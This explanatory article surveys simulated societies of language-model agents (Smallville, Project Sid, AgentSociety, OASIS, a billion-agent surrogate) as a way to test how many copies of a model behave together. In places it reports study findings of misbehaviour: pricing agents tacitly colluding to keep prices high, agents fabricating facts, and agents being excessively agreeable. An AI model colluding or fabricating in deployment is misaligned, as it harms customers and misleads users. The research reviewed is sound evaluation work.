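# Simulated societies of AI agents as tests of how AI systems behave in large numbers

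## What a simulated agent society is and why anyone would test a model in one

A simulated agent society is a software environment, such as a virtual town, market or discussion forum, in which many AI agents act side by side and respond to one another. A language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, makes each agent's decisions. An early example is Social Simulacra, a community of 1,000 simulated people that Park and colleagues developed in 2022, according to the survey *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (2024). A town of 25 agents followed a year later. Most of the early simulations imitated human communities. Some researchers now propose using simulated societies to test a candidate model, meaning one that a developer is considering for release. The developer could watch how a population of copies behaves, which tests of a single copy may not reveal.

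### One turn of one agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop so that it can observe, remember, use tools and act. The model itself only turns text into more text. The software and prompts around it, called the scaffold, provide the memory, the planning steps, the tools, the text that assigns a role, and the order in which agents take turns. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) divides a typical agent into a profile, a memory, a planning part and an action part. The profile often contains a persona, a description of the character or person the agent should act as.

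The experiment in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) is small enough to show how the parts of a simulation work together. Four agents each play a party that produces surplus electricity by day and needs electricity at night. Each can store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, request some back, or cut its own demand. An evening turn in this kind of simulation might go as follows, with invented figures. The scaffold sends the agent an observation that its battery holds 2 units, it needs 5 tonight, and the reserve holds 40. It then searches the agent's memory and adds an entry about last night, when another agent withdrew 12 units. Given this input, the model requests 6 units, 3 more than the agent needs, in case the reserve runs low. The scaffold converts the reply into an action, subtracts 6 from the reserve, and saves a note of the event. The next agent observes a reserve of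 34, and may well decide differently than if the first had taken only 3 and left 37.

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) formalizes this loop. At time t, agent i draws an action from a probability distribution P(action | o, m; ℓ), where o is what the agent observes, m is its mental state, including memory and beliefs, and ℓ is its configuration (model, prompt template and tools). A scheduler determines which agents act, a visibility rule determines what each agent sees, and a transition rule computes the next state of the world. The model is one part of ℓ, and much of what happens in the simulation depends on the other terms.

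A run is one complete execution of a simulation from its starting state. Agents draw their actions at random from a distribution, so runs with the same starting state can end differently, and an experimenter has to repeat them. A population is homogeneous if all its agents use the same model, even with different personas, and mixed if they use several.

An agent society is a population of agents that share an environment and affect one another over time. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter definition in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They require that each agent pursue its own objective and make its own decisions, that common rules bind the agents, and that the population be large and interact for long enough to produce patterns that cannot be explained by studying each agent separately. A team of coding agents with a planner, an executor and a reviewer does not qualify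 because they all serve a single goal. Lee and colleagues think that no existing system fully meets their definition, so the looser one is more practical for describing what researchers have built. In another of their examples, the copies of a commercial chatbot that serve enormous numbers of users are not a society under either definition because they do not influence one another.

### From rules to language models

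Simulated societies are much older than language models. In the economist Thomas Schelling's segregation model, households move when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and even mild preferences produce sharply divided neighbourhoods. In Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell's Sugarscape, simple agents gather sugar on a grid, and patterns such as group formation, cultural transmission and conflict emerge from local rules. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) traces its method to this tradition, including Epstein's principle that nobody has explained a social pattern until they have grown it in a simulation. According to *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), rule-based agents are poor at representing flexible communication, context-dependent reasoning and strategic adaptation. Language models can do all three to some degree, but they are less transparent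 than Schelling's households, whose rule fits in a sentence, because nobody can write down the rule that a language model follows.

### Stand-ins for people, or systems under study

Researchers build agent societies for two reasons, which *When Machines Meet Each Other* (2025) labels "AI for social science" and "social science for AI". In the first, agents stand in for people, because experiments on real communities are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. In the second, researchers study the AI systems themselves. *Is There Any Social Principle for LLM-Based Agents?* (2023) was an early call for social sciences tailored to agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli state that they do not treat their agents as proxies for human participants.

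The literature mixes the study of AI societies themselves with the simulation of human ones. Lee and colleagues want a science of AI societies, yet part of the evidence they cite comes from simulations built to imitate humans. This matters because a defect that makes a simulation useless for one aim can be harmless for the other.

In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, agents had to agree on a letter and could choose from the whole alphabet. Individual agents overwhelmingly picked A, and the population converged on A every time. This quirk of the model spoils the experiment for a researcher studying how people settle on a common name, but it is a finding for one who wants to know what many copies of the model will do. The same is true of what Li and Tao call stereotype completion, in which an agent given a short demographic persona falls back on familiar but inaccurate ideas about such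 people. A simulated electorate with this flaw is a poor guide to voters, but it does show how the model behaves when someone asks it to play a voter.

A simulation can also be better evidence about people than about AI systems. Suppose a team trains a model on records of human decisions until its agents bargain much as people do. That could improve a study of human bargaining, although Li and Tao warn that this kind of imitation often fails once incentives change. It would be little evidence about AI systems in use, because companies deploy other models with other instructions. A simulation that matched human data in 2024 still matches those data, but it becomes dated as evidence about AI systems when new models replace the old ones. The letter experiments used three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they show that an effect can occur in language models, but not how strong it is in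 current ones.

### From one copy to a population

An evaluation typically gives one copy of a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. After release, many copies run at once for different users, and the argument for testing populations starts from this difference. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of assistants that share an online service with limited capacity and have no way to negotiate with each other. Each can send requests aggressively for its own user or hold back. If too many are aggressive, the service slows down for everyone.

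A model that runs as many copies needs testing in a group only if the copies react to one another, or as Pierucci and colleagues put it, if "one agent's output becomes another's input". If the copies never affected each other, a thorough test of one would be enough, because the population's behavior would be the sum of its members' behavior. When they do interact, some outcomes come from the group as a whole rather than from any single copy, and there is reasonable evidence for three of these.

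In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 set prices in a simulated market. In preliminary checks, the agents came within 5 percent of the textbook answers for a monopolist and for sellers who compete once. But when two agents instructed to maximize long-run profit met repeatedly, prices settled about 22 percent above the competitive level, and the agents' written reasoning stressed the need to avoid price wars. Prices stayed at that level, without each increase triggering another.

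Shared norms can also form in a group of agents. In the main experiments of Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents met in random pairs. Both agents in a pair named a letter from a list, gaining points if the letters matched and losing points if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings, and the prompt never mentioned a wider population. All the agents still ended up using the same letter, and populations of 200 also reached agreement. When there were only two letters to choose from, agents with empty memories showed no preference, yet populations settled on one letter more often than the other, a bias that testing a single agent with an empty memory would have missed.

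The third is the collapse of a common resource, which no single agent's choice causes or prevents by itself. In one of the games that Willis and colleagues study, n players harvest a stock S, such as a forest, with a maximum size k. A restrained player takes S/2n in a round and an intensive player takes twice that. If a share x of the players shows restraint, the harvest leaves S′ = xS/2, which then grows to S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), up to the maximum k. When everyone is restrained, a full forest regrows completely. When nobody is, it disappears in the first round. In between, a small stock is multiplied by roughly 3x/2 each round, so it recovers only if more than two-thirds of the players show restraint.

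Group size made a large difference in this game. Strategies from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of selfish and public-spirited instructions. In groups of 64, even when all the instructions were public-spirited, total welfare was only halfway between the worst and best attainable. Each model wrote its strategy once, as computer code, and the code then played the game. The result therefore concerns the strategies that models devise, rather than the behavior of agents in the sense of a model running in a loop.

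*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that dynamics such as collusion and cascading failure "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". That seems too strong in principle. Ashery and colleagues traced the bias in their two-letter game back to individual agents. After one pair of failed meetings, the model chose the letter M 85 percent of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. The bias was already present in a single copy of the model, but only a test with the right history in memory would have exposed it. Willis and colleagues checked each strategy against all 5,461 possible opponent histories in a short four-player game, which they could do because every move was a choice between two options.

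Agents that converse in ordinary language have no such finite list. A population test is useful because the copies produce the histories they will actually present to each other, including ones a human tester would not think to write. This practical argument is weaker where the interaction is simple enough to list every case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also mentions an argument it calls speculative, that undesirable goals or capabilities might emerge from large numbers of simple systems. The pricing, letter and harvesting experiments provide no evidence for or against that claim.

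### Four questions for any simulation

Even if population tests are worthwhile in principle, a particular simulation may be a poor test, for example because its result comes from the scaffold rather than the model. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods in a market where the cheapest seller wins all the customers and standard pricing algorithms usually drive prices down towards cost. Language-model agents that read the raw history of their own and their rival's prices and set a new price every period could keep prices high. When agents instead saw summaries of past results and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods, their prices moved towards the competitive level when they played against each other. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how a company deploys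 the model and its prompt, as well as the model and prompt themselves. A developer who tests a candidate model in one scaffold has tested only that combination, so the result may not hold for a customer who builds a different scaffold.

Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the behavior of the real people or deployed systems it stands for. A simulation of people should be compared with human data, and a simulation of AI systems with records of agents in actual use. Li and Tao complain that researchers often accept a plausible transcript instead of making these comparisons. A conversation between two simulated shopkeepers can read naturally even when their decisions respond to different things than real shopkeepers' decisions would.

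A single run cannot show whether a result would happen again. When 24 agents settle on a letter in one run, the experimenter has one observation rather than 24, because the agents influenced one another. The bias that Ashery and colleagues found is visible only across many runs, since a single run would end with some letter even without a bias. Willis and colleagues drew 200 fresh groups for every mix of strategies they tested. Li and Tao find that much of the field instead presents a few selected trajectories and reports little about how much the runs differ.

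The remaining question is whether the simulation included the situations that matter. An interaction regime is a kind of situation, defined by who interacts, in what numbers, for how long, and with what tools, stakes and incentives. Results can change abruptly from one regime to the next. In the markets of Keppo and colleagues, prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two patient sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Pairing a patient seller with a short-sighted one lowered the two-seller figure to 10 percent, while pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21 percent. A developer who had simulated only the five-seller market would have seen almost no sign of collusion.

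## The Smallville town of 25 agents

Smallville, which followed Social Simulacra in 2023, was a game world in the style of *The Sims* with houses, a college, a pharmacy, a bar and a café. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put 25 agents in it and let them interact for two simulated days. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, credit Smallville with pioneering social simulation driven by language models. Park and colleagues wanted to create believable stand-ins for people, not to test AI systems. The stand-ins could serve as game characters, partners for rehearsing difficult conversations, or test users for a new social platform.

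All the agents used the same model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which then ran ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to developers on March 1, 2023, at a tenth of its predecessor's price (Willison, 2023, *1st March 2023*). GPT-4 was already available, but only by invitation. The model is now more than three and a half years old. OpenAI has since replaced the original version, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives October 23, 2026, as the shutdown date for the latest one. Nobody can rerun the town exactly as it was, and its agents' behavior is weak evidence about current models.

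### How an agent remembers, reflects and plans

Each agent started with a one-paragraph persona. John Lin's described him as a pharmacist who loves to help people, named his wife and son, and listed the neighbors he knew. The scaffold split the paragraph into phrases and stored each one as a memory in a list that Park and colleagues call the memory stream. It then kept adding to the list. Most entries are observations in plain English, such as "The refrigerator is empty" or a note of what a nearby agent is doing.

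The stream soon outgrows what the model can read at once. Summarizing all of it produced bland answers: Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the café, described her passions as collaborating on events and keeping the place clean and organized. The scaffold therefore selects memories that suit the moment, using a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of simulated hours since the agent last retrieved the memory. Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory is first stored, such as 2 for cleaning a room and 8 for asking a crush on a date. For relevance, the software turns the memory and the current situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computes how similar the lists are. It then rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value among the memories becomes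 0 and the highest becomes 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights (the α terms) to 1. The software puts as many of the top-scoring memories into the prompt as will fit.

Suppose Maria asks Isabella about Valentine's Day, and Isabella has only three memories. With invented figures, the retrieval would go as follows.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Similarity to the question | Rescaled recency + importance + relevance | Score |
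|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 1 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.14 | 1.14 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 5 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.82 + 0.20 + 0.00 | 1.02 |
| Isabella and Maria talked about a party | 24 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 | 2.00 |

The conversation about the party ranks first even though it is the oldest memory. After a day, its raw recency is only about 11 percent below that of the newest memory, but rescaling takes away the full point because nothing else in the list is older. The score is still in use. Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, part of a software library for agent simulations, contains an adapted version and credits the 2023 paper.

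Agents need a step called reflection to draw conclusions from the memories they retrieve. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold gives the model the agent's latest 100 memories and prompts it for three big questions they could answer. The scaffold then retrieves memories for each question and prompts the model for insights, along with the memories that support them. One such insight was that Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, is dedicated to his research. The scaffold stores the insights in the memory stream, so later reflections can build on them. Park and colleagues tested the effect of reflection by asking Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with. Using observations alone, he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he met often but only in passing. With reflection, he chose Maria, who also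 does research.

Planning keeps behavior consistent over a day. A model that received only Klaus's background and the current time would have him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one, since lunch is plausible at each of those times. The scaffold therefore has the model plan each day in five to eight broad pieces, then break those into hours and then into actions of 5 to 15 minutes.

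The plan can change at any step. The scaffold prompts the model with each agent's new observations to determine whether the agent should continue or react. In one example, John sees his son Eddy taking a walk. John's memories include Eddy's habit of walking when he is thinking about music, and the model's output is that John could ask him about his composition. The scaffold then rewrites John's plan from that minute on and generates a conversation, with each line based on what the speaker remembers about the other. An agent can later retrieve what it heard in a conversation, which is how news travels through the town.

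The model also updates the objects in the town. When Isabella makes espresso, the scaffold prompts the model for the coffee machine's new state, which changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". Because the same model chooses actions, rates memories and updates objects, it is hard to tell which results come from the model and which from the scaffold.

### The interviews

In the first of two evaluations, Park and colleagues interviewed individual agents at the end of a two-day simulation. They asked 25 questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. For example, they asked what the agent would be doing at 10 am the next day and what it would do if its breakfast were burning.

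The researchers compared five sets of answers. The full architecture produced one set, and three reduced versions produced one each: a version without reflection, a version without reflection or planning, and a version with no access to the memory stream. Paid crowdworkers wrote the fifth set. One worker per agent watched a replay of the agent's two days, looked through its memories and answered in character. The researchers replaced four workers whose answers failed a basic quality check.

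A hundred judges, recruited online, then each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked five answers to each of five questions from most to least believable. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players, so a higher score means more believable answers. The full architecture scored 29.89, the version without reflection 26.88, and the version without reflection or planning 25.64. The crowdworkers scored 22.95 and the version with no memory stream 21.21. Every pairwise difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the version with no memory stream.

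All four machine versions used the same model, so the results are good evidence that each part of the scaffold made the answers more believable. They don't show how a town without those parts would have developed, because the reduced versions answered from memories that the full version had accumulated. Park and colleagues think this choice made the measured gaps smaller than the true ones. They also describe the gap between the best and worst versions as eight standard deviations, but a standard deviation in TrueSkill measures uncertainty about a rating, not disagreement among the judges, and it shrinks as more rankings come in.

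### What believability measures

Believability is a goal borrowed from animation and game design, where a believable character gives "an illusion of life". The judges in this study had just watched two days of a character's life and could read its memories. They judged whether an answer suited that character, which is a sensible test for a game.

The evaluation is a weak test of whether the agents resemble real people. Park and colleagues did not compare the town with records of human behavior, although the same group later simulated real individuals, whose own answers can serve as a check. The judges also rated the crowdworkers' answers, which real people wrote, below three of the four machine versions. The workers may have made little effort, and Park and colleagues state that they did not intend these answers to represent the best that humans can do. Even so, ratings that place human answers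 this low probably do not measure closeness to humans.

Believability ratings are not evidence of how a deployed model behaves. The judges rated statements, including statements about what a character would do in an imagined emergency. A deployed model receives different instructions, works with real tools and users, and usually has no invented biography. An agent can also behave badly and still be rated highly. If the persona of John, the pharmacist, had described him as greedy, an agent that overcharged customers would have been more believable than one that did not. A developer needs to know how often a candidate model would overcharge customers in its actual job, which a believability ranking does not measure.

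### The party and the election

The second evaluation followed all 25 agents over two simulated days. Park and colleagues had given Isabella the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at the café from 5 to 7 pm on February 14, and had made another agent, Sam Moore, a candidate for mayor. No other agent knew about the party or the candidacy at the start. The researchers had also given Maria a crush on Klaus and written each agent's job, family and existing acquaintances into its persona.

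They did not script what followed. Isabella invited friends and customers as she met them and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café. Maria agreed to help, and that night she invited Klaus to the party. The paper's abstract attributes all this to a single suggestion by the user, which slightly overstates the suggestion's role, since her crush on Klaus made Maria's invitation much more likely. The training data presumably also included many accounts of Valentine's parties, so the model did not have to invent the idea of decorations or dates.

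At the end, Park and colleagues asked every agent whether it knew about the party and who was running for mayor. They checked each positive answer against the agent's memory to find the conversation in which it had heard the news, and found that none of the answers were made up. The number of agents who knew about the party had risen from 1 to 13, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy from 1 to 8.

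The measure of acquaintance was network density, the share of possible pairs in which each agent knew of the other. Density rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to about 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 agents. Six of the agents' 453 answers about one another were fabricated.

Five of the 12 agents who had heard about the party came. Of the seven who stayed away, three cited conflicts. One of them, a painter named Rajiv, was busy with an upcoming show. The other four expressed interest when asked but had not planned to go.

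These figures show that news could pass through the agents' conversations, memory and planning and still affect what some of them did a day later. That was an achievement for a 2023 model, which had many chances to lose track of the invitation. The figures are not evidence about human villages, because Park and colleagues had no human data on how fast an invitation spreads or how many guests turn up. The researchers also did not run the whole town with a component removed, so it is unclear whether the party would have happened without reflection, for example.

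### Errors and excessive politeness

Some of the errors were lapses of memory. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but told an interviewer that he had not been following the election closely. Tom remembered that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but was unsure whether there was a party. Agents also embellished what they knew. Isabella added that Sam would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed, and Yuriko credited her neighbor Adam Smith with writing *The Wealth of Nations*.

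Other errors concerned places. As agents learned about more locations, some began going to the bar for lunch. Some walked into an occupied bathroom because they took the word "dorm" to mean that several people could use it at once, and a few entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues expect clearer descriptions of the places to fix the bathroom and shop errors. They also warn that a carefully worded conversation might convince an agent of an event that never happened, but they did not test this.

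The agents were also too polite and cooperative. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended conversations by telling him it had been good talking to him "as always". Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to her party, and she rarely said no, even though the ideas did not fit her character. Over time her interests shifted, and she told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature.

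Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions, made the agents so polite. If so, the politeness is worth studying in other populations of AI agents, since copies of an agreeable model might also go along with each other's bad ideas. The evidence is thin because the paper gives examples but no count of how often agents agreed, and no second town ran on a differently trained model for comparison.

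### Cost and the single run

Simulating two days cost thousands of dollars in model fees and took several days of real time. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gives the launch price as $0.002 per 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). At that price, $1,000 pays for 500 million tokens, or 10 million per agent per simulated day. A later framework, *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), cuts the cost by replacing repetitive model calls with learned routines and by compressing the information that goes into conversations. Its tests also suggest that agents in a fixed environment produce only a limited range of behaviors, so running the same town for longer might reveal little new.

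The party and election results come from one run of the town. The 100 judges gave opinions about the agents, not data from further runs. The agents can organize a party, but nobody knows how often they would. Park and colleagues left longer simulations and comparisons between different models and settings to future work.

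## Simulations with thousands to a billion agents

Simulating 25 agents for two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars. Even at $1,000 for all 25, simulating a million agents the same way would cost $40 million, so projects with larger populations have had to spend less on each agent. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behavior. The number of decisions the model makes per agent, which is less than one in the largest runs, is a better guide to what a simulation can reveal about the model than the number of agents given in a paper's title.

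### A game world and a simulated city

*Project Sid* (2024), a technical report from the company Altera, describes societies of 50 to 100 agents in the video game Minecraft, where players gather materials, make tools and build. It also describes populations of 500 to 1,000 agents spread over several interacting societies. The agents ran on GPT-4o and could take any action in the game and talk to anyone they met.

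Altera wanted to measure what AI agents can achieve together, so its results are evidence about AI systems, specifically one model in an elaborate scaffold. Ten modules, including ones for memory, goals, speech and movement, run at the same time, and several can call the model at once. As a result, an agent's words and actions can conflict. If Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe, her speech module may answer "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a tool he doesn't have. To address this, Altera added a controller module that makes one high-level decision and passes it to the others.

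In one test, 25 agents that started too far apart to meet collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour. Some found fewer than 5 and the best found 30 to 40, about as many as a person with some Minecraft experience. The gap came mainly from where they started, with some in caves and others in rich terrain. In another test, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for four hours, or 12 days of game time. They formed clear likes and dislikes, which moved closer to neutral when Altera removed the module for social awareness.

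Altera's larger claims are that its agents took up specialized roles, followed and changed collective rules, and spread culture and religion. As with the party in Smallville, the agents probably drew on accounts of such institutions in the training data.

In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built a simulated city with more than 10,000 agents that stand in for people. Each agent has a personality, emotions, needs, finances and social ties, and it can travel, work, shop and talk to others. Their headline figure of 5 million interactions works out to about 500 per agent, which is also the average they give for a single simulated day. The figure includes contacts with the environment as well as with other agents, so it is not a count of conversations or model calls.

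Piao and colleagues report that the simulated city reproduced patterns from real-world studies of polarization, inflammatory messages, universal basic income, hurricanes and urban sustainability. The match supports using the city as a model of people, although the language model's training data may have described such studies, which would make matching them easier than predicting a new result. The match is weak evidence about AI systems in use, because they don't face many of the simulated situations, such as commuting or fleeing a hurricane.

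### A million users, most of them silent

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the social networks X and Reddit with up to a million agents, all running on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. When an agent's turn comes, a recommendation system selects posts for it to read. The model receives these posts and the agent's persona, and replies with a reason and one or more actions from a list of up to 21, such as reposting, following, commenting or doing nothing.

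The recommendation system influences the results alongside the model. The Reddit version ranks posts by a score:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀)/45,000

Here u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a popular post needs ten times the net upvotes to rank equally with one posted 12.5 hours later. Agents rarely see posts that rank low.

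The largest run had 196 well-connected agents and a million ordinary ones. It lasted 60 steps of three minutes each, or three simulated hours. In each step, an ordinary agent had a 1 percent chance of taking a turn, so ordinary agents averaged 0.6 turns each. The chance of never getting a turn was 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 percent, so more than half of the million agents did nothing. The run still used 24 A100 processors for up to a week.

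In that run, one agent posted true and false versions of four news stories. For all four, more of the later posts resembled the false version. Yang and colleagues conclude that misinformation is more influential than true information, but all the false versions carried hashtags such as #EducationCrisis and none of the true ones did. The difference may therefore come from style rather than falsehood.

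The checks against human data used much smaller groups. Yang and colleagues simulated the spread of 198 real Twitter posts, each among 100 to 700 users, and compared the first 150 minutes with the real spread. The error was about 30 percent, measured as the typical distance between the simulated and real curves divided by the real curve's final value. The number of people reached was about right on average, but the chains of reposts were too short. They also ran the simulation ten times for each of two posts. The results were stable for one post, but for the other, which competed with 33 additional posts, only six of the ten runs stayed close together.

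In another check, the researchers gave some Reddit comments an initial upvote or downvote, as in an earlier experiment with human users. After an upvote, agents and people behaved alike. After a downvote, people tended to compensate with upvotes, while agents followed the downvote. The simulation failed to reproduce human behavior in this case, but the result still shows how agents running on Llama-3-8B respond to a downvote.

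Yang and colleagues also had 196 agents discuss whether a novelist should risk a more ambitious book. The agents started with cautious views, set by their prompts, and became more extreme over time. The effect was stronger with a version of the model stripped of its safety training. This comparison is closer to what a developer needs because only the model changed. But all of these results come from a small model from 2024.

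### A billion agents in a lookup table

*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) presents Light Society, whose agents again stand in for people. Each agent has one of 10,000 profiles from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, so about 100,000 agents share each profile. The software connects the agents in a network and designates the best-connected 20 percent as influencers. An agent can agree with, disagree with or be neutral about a statement such as "AI automation will lead to mass unemployment". In each of 100 rounds, 1 percent of the influencers, about 2 million, contact all the non-influencers connected to them, who may then change their stance.

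The simulation looks up the result of each encounter in a table instead of running a language model. To build the table, Guan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash about 400,000 encounters for each statement, with the profiles and stances of both agents, and recorded the follower's new stance. They trained a surrogate, a small neural network that imitates the larger model, on these answers. They then computed the surrogate's answer for every possible encounter (10,000 × 10,000 profiles × 3 × 3 stances) and stored the 900 million results. The method uses one Gemini call for every 2,500 agents.

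When half the influencers agreed with the unemployment statement and half were neutral, followers moved toward agreement. When half disagreed and half were neutral, followers moved toward neutral. With the statement "The Earth is flat", the population moved toward disagreement even though no influencer disagreed, a result that a few conversations with Gemini would probably have suggested too.

Influence also runs only from influencers to followers. Followers contact nobody, so no agent's change of mind reaches another agent, and the simulation is not really an agent society. Guan and colleagues attribute a late rise in agreement to social proof from neighbors who had already changed their minds, but those neighbors could not contact anyone.

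Guan and colleagues did not check the billion-agent result against human opinions. They did compare the surrogate with the live model in a network of 10,000 agents, and the opinion curves kept roughly the same shape whether the surrogate handled none, some or all of the encounters. They also ran a bargaining game in which one agent proposes how to split 100 units of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The average offer was 41, within the range of 40 to 50 common among people.

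### What each saving removes

A small model makes each turn cheaper to run, but it may not use the options available to it. For the Twitter comparison, Yang and colleagues cut the list of actions to four, partly because of the model's limited capacity. A more capable candidate model might use options that a small one ignores, so a simulation run with small models in its place does not test the candidate.

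Activating few agents at a time is realistic for social media, where most users are silent at any given moment, but an agent that gets one turn cannot take revenge, keep a promise or learn from a mistake. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) notes that the standard OASIS agents do little long-term reflection or learning from feedback and cannot coordinate as a group. To study malicious groups, the researchers had to add shared channels, group memory and peer reflection. A developer would therefore learn very little from seeing no collusion in the standard version.

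Caching means storing the model's reply to a prompt and reusing it when the prompt comes up again. Light Society can also reuse a reply when a new prompt is similar to an old one. Caching hides both the different answer a live model might give once in a thousand times and any reaction it might have to a small change in wording.

Surrogates leave out the most model behavior. Gemini might refuse to answer or propose a compromise, but a table with three stances can't represent either response. A surrogate that is usually right about single encounters can also get the totals wrong. One version, trained on a statement about a future city on Mars, scored 0.843 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but its estimate of the share of encounters that changed a follower's mind was off by 7.1 percentage points. A later version scored slightly lower, 0.835, but its estimate was off by only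 2.5 points. Guan and colleagues therefore considered both measures when they chose a surrogate for the billion-agent run.

For a safety test, the most serious problem is probably the loss of rare behavior. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 turns, the roughly 600,000 turns of the largest OASIS run would have a more than 99 percent chance of including it at least once, provided the list of actions allowed it. A surrogate that had not learned the behavior would never produce it, even in a billion lookups.

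### Predicting a large run from small ones

Large runs are expensive even with these savings, so it would help to know in advance whether a pattern in a small group will survive in a big one. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, propose a way to find out, based on the following sum:

E(N) = Σⱼ qⱼ(N) · Δⱼ(N) + interactions

E(N) is how much a social mechanism, such as gossip, changes behavior in a population of N agents compared with the same population without it. Each j is a route by which information can reach a decision, q is the share of decisions that the information reaches, and Δ is the change in behavior when it does. Researchers can often work out q from the simulation's code, and they can measure Δ by giving the model one decision at a time. If researchers don't know every Δ, or if the routes affect each other in unknown ways,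 Wu and Xiao make no prediction about the total effect.

Suppose that when an agent refuses to share, the victim tells f others, and this gossip lasts for τ rounds. If a fraction k of the N agents refuse in each round, the chance that an agent has heard about its current partner is roughly k · f · τ/(N − 1), as long as the result is well below 1. With invented values of k = 0.5, f = 4 and τ = 10, the chance is 20 percent in a population of 101 and 2 percent in a population of 1,001.

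Wu and Xiao tested this idea on simple rule-based agents. As the population grew from 10 to 1,000, the share of decisions that gossip reached fell from 75 percent to 1.3 percent, and its effect almost disappeared. A public record kept the effect nearly constant. In a further experiment, the population size at which gossip failed grew in direct proportion to f · τ. An earlier version, in which agents had limited memory, did not show this relationship.

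The next experiment tested how language models respond to different kinds of information in a donation game, where an agent could give up one credit so that its partner received three. When the main model, Claude Sonnet, received a report that its current partner had refused to give in an earlier round, it stopped giving altogether. The same report about another agent had no detectable effect. A report about one agent therefore has a strong effect only when the recipient meets that agent, which becomes less likely as the population grows.

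Other prompts included the number of participants who had complained about the partner, with or without the percentage. The table shows the share of decisions, out of 24 for each figure, in which the model still gave after 25 complaints.

| Stated population | Claude Sonnet 5, count | Claude Sonnet 5, percentage | DeepSeek V4 Flash, count | DeepSeek V4 Flash, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 0% | 21% | 4% |
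| 200 | 71% | 96% | 50% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 100% | 17% | 54% |

The count prompts used milder wording, so only comparisons down a column are fair. With counts, Wu and Xiao detected no consistent effect of population size. With percentages, both models became more generous as the population grew and the same 25 complaints fell from 62.5 percent of it to 2.5 percent. All the prompts stated the population, so the models could have calculated the percentage from the count, but their decisions gave no sign that they did. A marketplace that displays "25 complaints" could therefore keep deterring cheating as it grows, while one that displays "2.5 percent" could lose that effect.

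Wu and Xiao also ran complete groups in which a script made one agent refuse to give. Agents punished others ten times in a group of 8, but gossip affected none of the 945 decisions in a group of 64. Testing only the small group would have made gossip look like a working safeguard.

Some predictions failed. Wu and Xiao expected Claude Sonnet 5 to ignore population size even when the prompt gave percentages, but population size still affected its behavior. When they applied the method to a published model by other researchers, they correctly predicted that cooperation would collapse, but at a population two to two and a half times too small. Claude Sonnet's rate of giving when it had no information also rose from about 60 to 93 percent within days, although the model name stayed the same. The method seems better at predicting whether a mechanism will weaken than exactly when. The results for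 language models come from a single type of game, and no outside body registered the predictions in advance.

### When more agents add information

More agents make averages more precise. If each of N agents independently has an even chance of choosing an option, the share that chooses it varies from run to run by about 0.5/√N, which is 5 percentage points with 100 agents, 0.05 points with a million and 0.0016 points with a billion. But adding agents to a homogeneous population does not correct the model's bias. If the model chooses the option 10 points more often than the people or other model it is compared with, every run is off by about 10 points.

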